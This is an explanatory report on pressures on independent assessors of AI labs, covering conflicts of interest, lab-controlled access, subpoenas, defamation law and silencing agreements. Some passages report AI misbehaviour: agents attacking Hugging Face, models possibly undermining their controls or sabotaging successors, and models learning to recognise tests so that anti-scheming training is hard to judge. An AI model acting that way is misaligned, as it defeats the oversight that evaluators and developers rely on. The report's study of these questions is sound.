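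Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, also signed. A few months earlier, his institute had given Anthropic the highest grade of any lab. Signing was compatible with that grade, since it was only a C+ and the best of nine companies can still be unsafe. But Tegmark has taken a public position on a company that his staff will have to assess again. Outside reviewers set the grades, but the staff choose the evidence knowing their chair's view.

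One of those reviewers, Sneha Revanur, had a more direct reason to resent a lab. She graded companies for the winter 2025 edition and founded Encode, a youth-led group that campaigns for AI regulation. OpenAI had subpoenaed Encode and other non-profits earlier that year. The institute says it chose reviewers without conflicts of interest. The subpoena gave Revanur no financial stake in the result, but she would find it harder to pass METR's test, which is whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment less.

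OpenAI still came second in that edition with a C+. One reviewer could have reduced that to a C by marking it down a full letter in a single domain. So either Revanur did not mark OpenAI down by that much, or OpenAI would have scored higher without her grades. The institute could check which is true by recalculating the score without them, but readers can't because they never see individual grades.

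## Dependence on companies for access and answers

Even an assessor with no donors or friends in the industry needs the labs to answer questions. In spring 2026, the nine companies in the *AI Safety Index* had about six weeks to return a survey before evidence collection ended, and they were not required to reply. Third-party evaluators depend on labs for much more than answers. This dependence also affects assessors who compare labs, because they use what the evaluators publish.

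### What a lab can give, delay or withhold

| Need | How a lab can give it | How a lab can delay or limit it | What outsiders do without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey answers | Return the questionnaire | Reply after the evidence closes, or skip awkward questions | Rely on public documents and press reports |
| Unreleased models | Share early versions with the safety filters off | Send a nearly final version days before launch | Test the public product, with filters and usage limits on |
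| Internal documents | Open training records and internal test results | Consider requests one at a time | Take the published summary on trust |
| Time | Allow weeks for testing and retesting | Cut the test short to protect a launch date | Publish less certain results |
| Staff attention | Appoint someone to answer questions | Answer slowly | Miss context and perhaps misread the evidence |

Labs do give outsiders some access. OpenAI said in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025) that outside testers of its o3 model had received early versions as well as the final candidates.

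A lab that wants to be unhelpful can usually respond slowly instead of refusing. But labs also have ordinary reasons for being slow. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that testers could leak trade secrets, that those who work with several labs could carry knowledge between them, and that supervising visitors takes staff time. An assessor who has waited three weeks for a reply therefore can't tell whether last year's report caused the delay.

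### When a lab does not reply

xAI had answered the institute's survey for every earlier edition that asked for one. In its answers for winter 2025, which the Future of Life Institute published, xAI said that it had commissioned outside testing, though it didn't name the testers. At least one of them had used a model without safety training for more than five weeks, the longest access any lab reported in that edition. Testers could publish after xAI had reviewed their work and possibly redacted it.

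xAI didn't reply to the Future of Life Institute in summer 2026, so the institute couldn't follow up on the company's earlier answers. In its entry on xAI's outside testing, the institute reports only that the system card doesn't specify any. xAI may have stopped the testing or just stopped describing it. The institute concedes that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice.

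Any way of scoring questions that a lab doesn't answer has a drawback. Reviewers who count a missing answer as a failure may mark down a lab that does good work and says little about it, but if they ignore missing answers, a lab with something to hide scores better by not responding.

The five labs that replied to the survey in 2026 all ranked above the four that didn't. Replying counts directly for only one of the 37 indicators, so that credit can't explain the pattern by itself. Labs with better practices have more to report, and their answers give reviewers more to reward. Z.ai, which replied, finished 0.01 ahead of Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, so replying could easily have determined their order.

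The institute doesn't explain why xAI didn't answer. xAI had received a D in the winter and may have concluded that answering did it little good, or it may have missed the deadline.

### The price of candour

Bak-Coleman invents an evaluator who worries that a lab won't invite him back unless his report is glowing. Two quantities determine how much this worry should matter. Let V be the value of future access to the assessor, and p the probability that a harsh report would end it. Since a lab might end access anyway, p should include only the extra risk that the harsh report creates. The expected price of candour is then

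p × V

An assessor who weighs only costs and benefits will publish the harsh report if doing so is worth more to them than pV.

Suppose a small evaluator values another year of access to a lab at $400,000, counting the research it couldn't do elsewhere and the grants that research would attract. It thinks a harsh report has a 25% chance of ending that access, so its expected loss from publishing one is $100,000. If it values publishing the harsh version at $60,000, it does better by softening the report, even though nobody at the lab has threatened it.

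Guaranteed access lowers the chance that publishing will end an evaluator's work with a lab. If a contract promised a second year whatever the report concluded, the evaluator might still see a 5% chance that the lab would find a pretext to end the work. The expected loss from publishing would fall to $20,000, and the evaluator would publish.

Methods that need no permission instead lower V, the value that depends on the lab. If the evaluator could get three-quarters of the same value from public documents and released models, only $100,000 would depend on the lab. At the original 25% risk, the expected cost of candour would be $25,000. Zach Stein-Perlman scored labs for AI Lab Watch from public sources, so he had almost no access to lose.

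Other labs may also react to the harsh report. If three more labs each offered access worth $400,000, and each had a 5% chance of shutting the evaluator out after reading it, the evaluator's expected loss would rise by $60,000. A reputation for honesty might also win invitations, which would offset some of that loss.

The calculation uses the assessor's own estimate of p, which may be too high. METR published weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its AI agents in October 2026. A month later, according to terms quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI had preliminarily agreed to another test of its monitoring, so METR evidently didn't lose its access by reporting the weaknesses. But OpenAI could fix those weaknesses, and dropping METR just then would have brought it bad publicity. A lesser-known evaluator with a more damaging finding might be more likely to lose access.

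### Who decides what testers publish

For its summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute used survey answers and system cards to record what each lab lets outsiders publish about pre-release tests of its models.

| Lab | Terms for publishing pre-release tests |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Testers may publish after Anthropic reviews and possibly redacts their work. Anthropic also writes its own summary. |
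| OpenAI | Testers need prior approval. OpenAI has the final say over what appears in its system cards. |
| Google DeepMind | The lab publishes its own summary and has the final say over it. |
| Meta | Not specified. Meta summarised Apollo Research's findings itself. |
| xAI | Not specified. |
| Z.ai | None, because Z.ai commissioned no outside tests before release. |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud, Mistral | No public information. |

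It is fairly natural for a lab to have the final say over its own system card, and OpenAI says it shows testers its summaries so that they can check the facts. Testers can publish freely about a released model if they test it independently. They face a tighter restriction on what they publish outside the system card about versions they saw before release.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reproduces excerpts from the company's contracts with outside testers. Under these contracts, testers must submit publications for written approval, and the outputs of unreleased models are confidential, including work the testers produced with those models. The definition of confidential information covers individual snapshots, which are versions of a model saved during development.

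If a tester finds that an early snapshot deceives its users and OpenAI retrains the model before releasing it, the tester still needs OpenAI's permission to describe the deception, because the public never gets the early snapshot. Without that permission, readers would learn that the released model behaved well but not how close the lab had come to releasing one that didn't. One excerpt lifts most confidentiality duties after two years, when newer models will probably have replaced the one in question.

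OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Both are sensible reasons, and METR, Apollo and the security company Irregular have all published reports on its models after such reviews. However, the excerpts don't limit the grounds on which OpenAI may refuse to approve a publication. They also make the contract's terms confidential, so a tester bound by them would need permission to tell readers what it had agreed to.

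### What evaluators usually get

Charnock and colleagues separate access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time. A tester with black-box access to the model can send prompts and read the replies, sometimes including the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives the tester a full view of those workings and the ability to retrain the model.

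They combine these into three access levels:

- AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, which might suit a minor update.
- AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, for a model with significantly greater abilities.
- AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. It might suit a model whose release depends on the result.

The European Union's Code of Practice requires "appropriate" access without specifying what that means in practice. Charnock and colleagues think their access levels match the Code's three standards, from "best practice" at AL1 to "more innovative" methods at AL3.

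Outside evaluators, they report, are often limited to black-box access and get little information about the model, much of which they cannot verify. The evaluators usually have only days to work. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

The labs' survey answers sound more generous because the Future of Life Institute asked each lab for the longest period of access it had given any tester. In 2026, OpenAI and Google DeepMind both answered two to three weeks. In the winter edition, Google DeepMind had answered three to five weeks for an earlier model. None of the nine labs appears to have had independent experts check the tests it ran for dangerous abilities in the model under assessment.

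More access can also help a lab. Charnock and colleagues argue that testers with more time can rerun a surprising result, which makes them less likely to exaggerate a danger or miss one.

### From a pledge to four agreements

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, several company heads called for outsiders to work inside the labs. The AI Evaluator Forum's letter of 18 September cites posts by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk of xAI. xAI had not answered the institute's survey that spring.

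Altman promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes this as access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. It recommends continuous assessments, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

OpenAI then published its own principles for outside assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these include giving the company time to fix problems before findings are published. Such a delay is standard for security flaws, because publishing them early could help attackers. But it also lets a lab announce the fix along with the problem, which makes for a milder headline.

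On 16 November, OpenAI named four organisations in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*:

- Apollo Research will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and will publish two reports.
- METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for good results. METR will set its own priorities within that run.
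- Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's internal tests for deception, manipulation and similar behaviour.
- Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of OpenAI's models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

Goodfire's work sounds closest to white-box access, but Goodfire has the least obligation to inform the public. Transluce will be able to read models' raw chains of thought, but by Charnock and colleagues' definitions that is still black-box access to the model. Transluce mostly gains information, including unpublished tests and many transcripts from earlier runs.

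Under the terms described in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access, and sees the report before publication. It can request redactions of non-public information. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the full, unredacted findings.

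Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it can't publish results about such models. This restriction resembles the rule on unreleased snapshots in OpenAI's 2025 contracts.

The new terms are better than the 2025 excerpts in one important respect, which is that Transluce can publish what access it requested, what OpenAI refused, and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo negotiated similar rights. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls these "meta-transparency" and describes them as an essential part of the agreement. Readers will know that evidence is missing, even though they still won't see it, and OpenAI will have to weigh the embarrassment of each refusal.

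Transluce gives some support to the critics who found the agreements narrower than Altman's pledge, calling its own access "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers considered the conditions unacceptable. Sydney Von Arx of the safety group Nightingale told NPR that limits on talking to staff matter because staff "help you find your blind spots." Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, responded that the company was giving deep access to some of its researchers' most sensitive tools and models.

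Ahmad's description and the critics' complaint can both be accurate, because access can be deep in a few places and absent elsewhere. But Altman's promise implied breadth too. An employee who sees something odd can ask a colleague the same afternoon, whereas Transluce would lose a sixth of its pilot if it had to wait a week for permission to look further. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents the programme as fulfilling commitments under a White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's pledge, so it may not think it still has to provide employee-like access.

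The next phase also gives Transluce something to lose. The pilot should end in mid-January, and Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow it with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader and deeper access. They haven't settled the details, so Transluce could be writing its first public report while negotiating its second assessment, when V is high and no contract has yet reduced p.

### When access produces evidence

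Apollo Research argues for embedding evaluators in AI companies partly because a misaligned model could sabotage its own successor during development. The developer's training records and monitoring logs might reveal sabotage that isn't evident in the finished product.

The think tank Brookings objected to the September pledges in its article *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026), which asks how anyone can make sure that access produces useful results. Part of the answer is that a clean result is informative only if the testers would probably have found a problem had there been one.

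Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous tendency, and that a short test would reveal it one time in ten. The test never raises a false alarm. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the tendency is still about 18%. If deeper access let testers catch the tendency seven times in ten, a clean result would reduce the chance to

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

Extra access is valuable to the extent that it raises the chance of detecting a problem, which may be only a little if the model can recognise the tests. In 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a training method meant to stop models from covertly pursuing the wrong goals. The method significantly reduced this behaviour in their tests, but the models also became better at recognising that they were being tested, which made the improvement harder to interpret.

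Cotra adds that companies rarely make standardised claims about safety that an outsider could clearly confirm or refute. Labs report results on alignment tests, but even an evaluator working inside the lab would find it hard to tell whether training made a model safer or taught it to do well on those tests.

Apollo Research's response, set out in its principles for this work, is to build each assessment around specific claims that evidence could disprove. At OpenAI, it will examine four such claims. One is that models have not attempted to undermine their controls during internal use, which a single clear case in the logs would refute. Another is that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, which is harder to settle because finding none could mean that the model is safe or that the tests were weak.

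The Future of Life Institute grades labs' outside testing on how comprehensive it is, how deep the evaluators' access is and how free they are. A lab could improve on all three by signing an agreement, before its evaluators have found anything. Apollo's four months of assessments at OpenAI will run into March 2027, so if the institute publishes another winter edition of its grades on its usual schedule, its reviewers will have to decide how much credit to give OpenAI for unfinished assessments.

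## Subpoenas, lawsuits and silencing contracts

A lab can use the courts to put pressure on assessors, even those who work only from public documents and need nothing from the lab. In 2025, while defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, OpenAI demanded documents from at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. One was the Future of Life Institute, which published a new edition of the *AI Safety Index* two months after receiving the demand.

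### The OpenAI subpoenas

A subpoena is a legal order to hand over documents or give evidence. In a US federal case, either side's lawyers can issue one without first asking a judge, even to people outside the case. Musk was suing to stop OpenAI from restructuring as a for-profit company, a plan that many non-profits also opposed.

*These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI* (Field, 2025) lists the other recipients as Encode, The Midas Project, the San Francisco Foundation, the campaign group Ekō, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, and the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity. OpenAI also sent personal subpoenas to some of the people who ran these groups. A sheriff's deputy brought one to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he sat down to dinner with his wife.

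OpenAI's Jason Kwon later published the company's nine requests to Encode, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15* reproduces them. Six concerned Musk, his attempt to buy OpenAI, or coordination with him, Meta or the Future of Life Institute. The other three were much broader. They asked for the name of everyone who had ever given Encode money, with amounts and dates, every document Encode had about OpenAI's governance, and everything it had on SB 53, a California AI transparency bill that Encode was supporting and the governor had not yet signed.

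Tyler Johnston, the founder and only employee of The Midas Project, received similar demands. He said they amounted to asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public he had spoken to about the restructuring. He wrote that if OpenAI had simply asked whether Musk funded him, he would have said no.

Kwon said that Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Musk's arguments without fully disclosing its funding, and that OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. The other groups had also opposed the restructuring, so Musk might have been backing them too. OpenAI's lawyer Ann O'Leary said the company was looking for funders with "direct equity stakes in competitors". According to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*, one of OpenAI's clues was that the chair of the Coalition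 for AI Nonprofit Integrity lived in a house owned by a company called Tesla Place. The elderly couple behind the company had named it after the street's old name.

OpenAI did have a legitimate reason to ask about Musk. It had accused him of harassing it to help his own AI company, and in August 2025 a judge ruled that he had to face that claim, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Loses Court Bid to Dismiss OpenAI’s Harassment Claim* (2025). If Musk had secretly paid for the non-profits' campaigns, that would have been relevant evidence.

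But this reason doesn't explain the three broadest requests. Michael Page, a former litigator who once worked at OpenAI and later campaigned alongside several of the recipients, accepts that OpenAI could seek evidence about Musk if its requests were narrow and well founded. He points out that Encode's brief already included information about its funding, and that Ekō, The Midas Project and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology had filed no brief at all. They had all campaigned publicly against the restructuring.

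Kwon replied that requests for "all" documents are standard, and that lawyers for the two sides then negotiate them down. The journalist Timothy Lee suggested that OpenAI might have hired aggressive lawyers and failed to supervise them. That is plausible, although Kwon defended the requests. The evidence shows that the demands exceeded their stated purpose, but not that anyone at OpenAI set out to frighten critics.

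OpenAI's own head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote that "this doesn't seem great" and that the company should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". He added that saying so might put his whole career at risk. *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California's AI safety law* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, also criticised the "dishonesty & intimidation tactics" in the company's policy work. It also reports that Calvin praised OpenAI's safety research.

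None of the requests that Kwon published mentions a scorecard or a grade. OpenAI was pursuing opponents of its restructuring, and its subpoenas reached assessors because some of them also campaign. An academic who had only graded OpenAI's safety framework would probably not have received a subpoena. The distinction is of little help to the Future of Life Institute or The Midas Project, which can't easily separate records of their assessments from those of their campaigns.

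### How the demands ended

Anyone who receives a subpoena for documents in a federal case can object in writing. The side that issued it must then ask a judge to enforce it or drop the demand. Encode objected, saying that Musk didn't fund it and that it would hand over nothing. OpenAI never replied. Johnston also avoided producing everything OpenAI asked for. In October 2025, Kwon said that the period for gathering evidence had closed and that most of OpenAI's questions remained unanswered.

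A magistrate judge had let OpenAI gather evidence about Musk's bid for the company, but in August he said the court was reconsidering, "having seen the scope of the discovery" that OpenAI was attempting. Koenig (2025) reports in *OpenAI Denied Discovery On Musk's Buy Offer, Meta's Role* that the judge then ruled that OpenAI would have to wait for evidence on the bid and on any part Meta had played in it. The Future of Life Institute received its subpoena about five weeks later.

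No court appears to have ruled on the non-profits' own objections or ordered any of them to comply. Musk lost at trial in May 2026 because he had sued too late, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). His loss removed much, but perhaps not all, of the original need for the documents. *Sam Altman finally stood up to Elon Musk* explains that the judge had postponed OpenAI's harassment claims until after the first trial. Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*, reported that Musk's lawyers were preparing an appeal and a possible second phase of the case.

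The non-profits would have had good arguments if a judge had heard them. In *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), the federal appeals court that covers California held that the constitutional right to associate can protect a campaign's internal messages from its opponents in a lawsuit. The US Supreme Court took a similar view of donors' names in 2026, in a case about a state attorney general's subpoena to a group of anti-abortion pregnancy centres. According to Jenner & Block's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*, all nine justices agreed that the group could challenge the demand in federal court, and noted that such demands inevitably deter people from exercising their rights. In October 2026, a court blocked a subpoena from West Virginia's attorney general to environmental groups, according to Reason's *Court Blocks W. Va. AG's Subpoena to Environmentalist Nonprofits*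 (2026). Both later cases involved government subpoenas, so a company's opponents can't rely on them directly.

### How a weak case does harm

A strategic lawsuit against public participation, or SLAPP, is a lawsuit meant mainly to burden a critic with expense and worry. The person suing doesn't need to win. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, but it can impose some of the same burdens.

The Midas Project took in less than $75,000 in the year before its subpoena. If a lawyer charges $500 an hour and spends 40 hours reading the demand, sorting documents and writing objections, the bill is $20,000. If the company then goes to court to enforce the subpoena, another 60 hours would bring the bill to $50,000, more than two-thirds of the watchdog's annual income. The same sum is one ten-millionth of the value of a company worth $500 billion. Lawyers represented Encode for free, which Calvin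 said saved it thousands or tens of thousands of dollars.

A full lawsuit is more dangerous. Suppose a critical report carries a 2% chance of a suit that would cost a small organisation $300,000 to defend, four times its annual income. The organisation could probably find the expected cost of $6,000, but an actual suit would force it to close. A cautious director might drop the report to avoid that risk, even if every sentence in it was true.

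Organisations can normally insure against this small risk of ruin for an affordable premium. Johnston tried to buy insurance after receiving the subpoenas, but every insurer he approached turned him down, at least one explicitly because of the dispute between OpenAI and Musk. "It kind of made us uninsurable," he told Field. The subpoenas therefore left his organisation more exposed to the next legal threat, although OpenAI had never accused it of breaking a law.

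The subpoenas could also frighten sources. The Midas Project had helped produce The OpenAI Files, a 50-page report that drew on confidential conversations with former employees. A lab employee who hears that the company's lawyers are demanding a watchdog's messages may decide not to write to that watchdog, even if the watchdog hands over nothing.

The subpoenas didn't silence these organisations. The Future of Life Institute kept grading OpenAI, and The Midas Project soon accused the company of breaking the law. But they were already outspoken critics. Johnston thought he might have given in if he had been "a bit more green", and a researcher who decided against starting a scorecard would leave no public record of that decision.

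Legal disputes can become expensive. Musk's company X sued Media Matters, a left-leaning group that monitors the press, in 2023 over a report that advertisements on X had appeared next to pro-Nazi posts. Media Matters laid off staff in 2024, and the New York Times reported in 2025 that the group had spent about $15 million in legal fees to fight X and related government investigations.

### What US law protects

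No lab appears to have sued an assessor over a safety grade, so the best guide is what happened when companies sued people who had rated other things.

To win a defamation case in the United States, a company has to prove that someone published a false statement of fact that damaged its reputation. In *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990), the Supreme Court held that a statement framed as an opinion can still be defamatory if it implies a fact that can be proven false. A company that is a public figure, as a leading AI lab probably would be, must also show "actual malice", which means that the writer knew the statement was false or had serious doubts about it, so an honest mistake is not enough.

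The Supreme Court applied this test to a product review in *Bose v. Consumers Union* (1984). A 1970 *Consumer Reports* review of a Bose loudspeaker said that the sound of individual instruments tended to wander "about the room". At trial, the magazine's engineer testified that he had meant the sound moved along the wall between the speakers. The trial judge didn't believe that an intelligent person could have confused the two, found actual malice, and later awarded Bose about $115,000. The Supreme Court held that appeal judges must examine the evidence of malice for themselves, and decided that a poor choice of words to describe an ambiguous experience wasn't a knowing lie.

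Consumer Reports won the case Bose brought over three words in a review, but the dispute lasted 14 years. The magazine had more trouble with Suzuki, which sued in 1996 over a 1988 rating of the Suzuki Samurai as "not acceptable" because the car tipped up in tests. An appeals court later let the case go towards trial because there was evidence that staff had changed the test course until the car failed. The two sides settled in 2004 without any payment. An assessor therefore has little protection if a jury could conclude that they rigged the test.

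Judgements that combine several kinds of evidence have done better in court. In 1993, after a Colorado school district hired two other agencies to rate its new bonds, Moody's published an unsolicited comment that the outlook for the district's debt was negative. The district sued and lost because an appeals court thought the comment was too vague to prove false. In a closer parallel, a charter airline sued a company that had given it a poor safety rating, and a federal appeals court ruled against the airline in 2005. The rating relied partly on data that anyone could check, but the court held that interpreting the data was subjective.

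A letter grade from the *AI Safety Index* seems even safer. Mistral could argue that its F was unfair, but a court would have no correct grade to compare it with. The factual claims supporting a grade are riskier. If an assessor writes that a lab never tested a model for biological risks, and the lab has a dated record of the test, a court could establish that the claim is false and would then ask what the assessor knew.

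The Midas Project took more of this kind of risk in February 2026. Nolan (2026) reported its allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53, by then in force, when it released its GPT-5.3-Codex model. The watchdog argued that OpenAI had classed the model as a high cybersecurity risk without applying the safeguards that its own framework required. OpenAI read the framework differently and said it was "confident in our compliance". An allegation of lawbreaking is easier to test in court than a grade such as a C+, but it is also more useful to a regulator, who can investigate it.

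SaferAI published its reasoning for every score, and any factual sentence in it could be wrong. An assessor worried about being sued might publish only letter grades, which would be safer but much less informative. But publishing the evidence has a legal advantage too, because US courts tend to protect an opinion when readers can see the true facts behind it. Sending labs a draft also helps, provided the assessor takes corrections seriously, because ignoring a documented correction could later look like evidence of actual malice.

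### Early dismissal and the case against a research group

About four-fifths of US states have laws against strategic lawsuits against public participation (SLAPPs). California's lets a defendant ask the court to strike out a claim that arises from speech on a public issue. The request normally halts the gathering of evidence, and the company suing has to show early on that it could win. If it can't, it pays the defendant's legal fees. There is no equivalent federal law, and federal courts disagree about how much of the state laws to apply. The state laws target lawsuits, so they wouldn't normally have helped the non-profits that OpenAI subpoenaed.

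*X Corp. v. Center for Countering Digital Hate* shows what such a law can do and how a company may try to avoid it. The centre, a non-profit, had published reports on hate speech and misinformation on X. In 2023, X sued it for tens of millions of dollars in lost advertising. X accused the centre of breaking X's terms of service by automatically collecting posts, and of improperly obtaining data through another organisation's login. It didn't claim that the reports were defamatory, which would have required it to prove them false.

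Judge Charles Breyer dismissed the case in March 2024, applying California's law to the claims it covered. He wrote that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X appealed to the Ninth Circuit, which had decided *Perry*. Unlike OpenAI's subpoenas, X's lawsuit targeted the research itself. An AI lab that disliked a scorecard could try the same approach if the assessor had tested its models under a user agreement. The lab's case would be much weaker if the assessor had only read published frameworks.

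### Assessors outside the United States

In an English defamation case, a defendant who relies on truth has to prove it, whereas in the United States the company would have to prove that the statement was false. English law does require a company to show that the statement caused, or was likely to cause, serious financial loss, and it protects honest opinions and responsible writing in the public interest. But the loser usually pays much of the winner's costs, so a small assessor risks paying for two sets of lawyers. A 2023 law provides for early dismissal of lawsuits meant to silence critics (SLAPPs), but only if they concern economic crime.

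In France, where SaferAI is based, companies can also sue over *dénigrement*, or disparagement of their products. Even accurate information can qualify, unless it concerns a matter of general interest, has a sufficient factual basis and is expressed with restraint. Yuka, a French app that scores food, lost three cases in 2021 after it gave cured meats low scores and linked them to a petition against nitrites. Appeal courts reversed all three decisions within about two years. The petition had been part of the complaint, so assessors who attach a campaign to a grade may increase their legal risk.

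The European Union adopted a directive against SLAPPs in 2024 and gave member states until May 2026 to put it into national law. It lets courts dismiss clearly unfounded claims early and make the claimant pay, but only in cross-border cases. A 2010 US law gives American assessors some protection by stopping American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that don't meet American free-speech standards.

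### Agreements that keep sources quiet

Former employees are often the only people who can tell an assessor whether a lab follows its published framework. A non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise a company, can stop them from talking even if the company never contacts the assessor.

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements. Employees who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not reveal that the agreement existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign. He believed he was giving up about 85% of his family's net worth, and the New York Times later put the value of his shares at about $1.7 million.

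Few people could afford that choice. The agreements were especially damaging to assessors because they were secret. If an assessor contacted ten former employees and none criticised the lab, they might all have thought well of it, or they might all have signed. An assessor who didn't know about the agreements would have counted their silence in the lab's favour.

Altman said the company had never taken back anyone's shares and he was embarrassed not to have known about the clause. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI similar powers. Within days of the first report, OpenAI had dropped the clause from its standard exit papers and released most former employees from their promises. Kokotajlo kept his shares. In his comments on the subpoenas, Achiam called the episode the company's most significant crisis and praised Kokotajlo as "genuinely heroic". OpenAI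 corrected the agreements quickly once they became public, but it did not do the same with the subpoenas.

Anthropic had used similar promises in severance agreements, though there is no sign that it threatened shares people had already earned. After a critic raised the subject in summer 2024, co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the practice could conflict with the company's mission. He said Anthropic had stopped it, that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company wouldn't enforce the agreements against anyone who raised safety concerns. This commitment appears not to cover other criticism, and a former employee might not know whether a complaint about lobbying, for example, counts as a safety concern.

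The Future of Life Institute's 2026 index notes that Meta has gone further and enforced such an agreement. In the best-known case, Meta took action against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director who published a memoir about the company in 2025. An arbitrator temporarily barred her from promoting it because of a severance agreement she had signed in 2017. The order didn't bind her publisher, and the book became a bestseller. Her memoir did not compare AI labs, but a Meta employee thinking of speaking to an assessor would have noticed the case.

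### Terms of use

People who test a released model usually have to accept the company's terms of use. These commonly forbid trying to bypass safety measures or extract information about how the model works, which safety testers may need to do. The company can enforce the terms by closing an account, without going to court or giving the researcher much chance to object.

In September 2024, OpenAI emailed some users who had tried to uncover the hidden reasoning of its new o1 model, warning that they could lose access after further violations. One recipient was Marco Figueroa, who ran a Mozilla programme that pays people for finding security flaws in AI models. OpenAI had a commercial reason to hide the reasoning, since competitors could use it to train their own models, but an automatic filter can't easily distinguish competitors from safety researchers.

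Some bans have followed criticism more closely. The image-generation company Midjourney repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen in the winter of 2023–24, while he was showing that its system could reproduce scenes from films. In 2021, Facebook closed the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertising. The company said a privacy agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission required the closures, but a commission official publicly contradicted this.

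Hundreds of researchers have signed an open letter asking AI companies for a safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban people who test models in good faith. Without one, the risk to researchers depends on their methods. A ban would hardly affect SaferAI's ratings, which rely on published frameworks. But a team comparing how nine labs' models respond to dangerous requests would need an account with each lab, and losing one halfway through would leave it with complete results for only eight.

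## Do the published grades show signs of pressure?

Ties, dependence and legal threats give assessors reasons to grade a lab more leniently or harshly. If they act on those reasons, assessors with different ties should grade the same lab differently.

The table compares four assessors' scores for the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute grades. SaferAI's scores come from Stelling and colleagues, although SaferAI updated its online ratings in July 2026. Wan and colleagues produced the Stanford scores, and Stein-Perlman produced the AI Lab Watch scores.

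| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 (maximum 4.3) | SaferAI (%) | Stanford index, December 2025 (out of 100) | AI Lab Watch, July 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | 34 | 46 | 27 |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | 33 | 35 | 17 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | 20 | 41 | 21 |
| Meta | 1.32 | 21 | 31 | 5 |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | – | – | – |
| Alibaba | 0.87 | – | 26 | – |
| xAI | 0.65 | 16 | 14 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | – | 32 | 1 |
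| Mistral | 0.33 | – | 18 | – |

The scores also differ in age. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) graded Anthropic on Claude 4 and OpenAI on o3, which the companies have long since replaced.

Of the five labs that all four assessors cover, every assessor put Anthropic first and xAI last. If they had ranked the labs at random, the chance of all four agreeing on first and last place would be 1 in 8,000. They disagree about the middle, where the institute and SaferAI put OpenAI ahead of Google DeepMind and the other two reverse that order. Stein-Perlman gave Google DeepMind 26% for planning and OpenAI 0%, while SaferAI gave OpenAI 35% for governance and Google DeepMind 11%.

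### Do closer ties go with higher scores?

At least four of the scores these assessors have published involve a known tie between the assessor and the company.

The closest tie is between SaferAI and G42, whose framework SaferAI helped to write. None of the other three assessors grades G42, so SaferAI's grade can't be compared with another. G42's third place depends heavily on governance, where it scored 38% against a median of 20%. With a median governance score, its total would fall from 24% to just under 20%, and it would come fifth. Much of the governance score is easy to check, though. G42's framework names the members of a management committee for AI risk, which earned it 90% on a criterion where ten of the other eleven companies scored zero. SaferAI's help may therefore have raised the score by improving the framework, not through lenient grading.

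One of the Stanford index's lead authors left for Google after the scores were final. Google came second of the five labs in that index, but Google DeepMind also came second in AI Lab Watch, which had no such tie to Google.

The institute has an Anthropic investor on its board and ranked Anthropic first. The other graders also ranked Anthropic first. Stein-Perlman, who had no funding to protect, gave it the largest proportional lead, scoring it 29% above the second-placed lab, compared with 17% for the institute and 3% for SaferAI. Elon Musk was an early donor to the institute, but the institute gave his company, xAI, an F.

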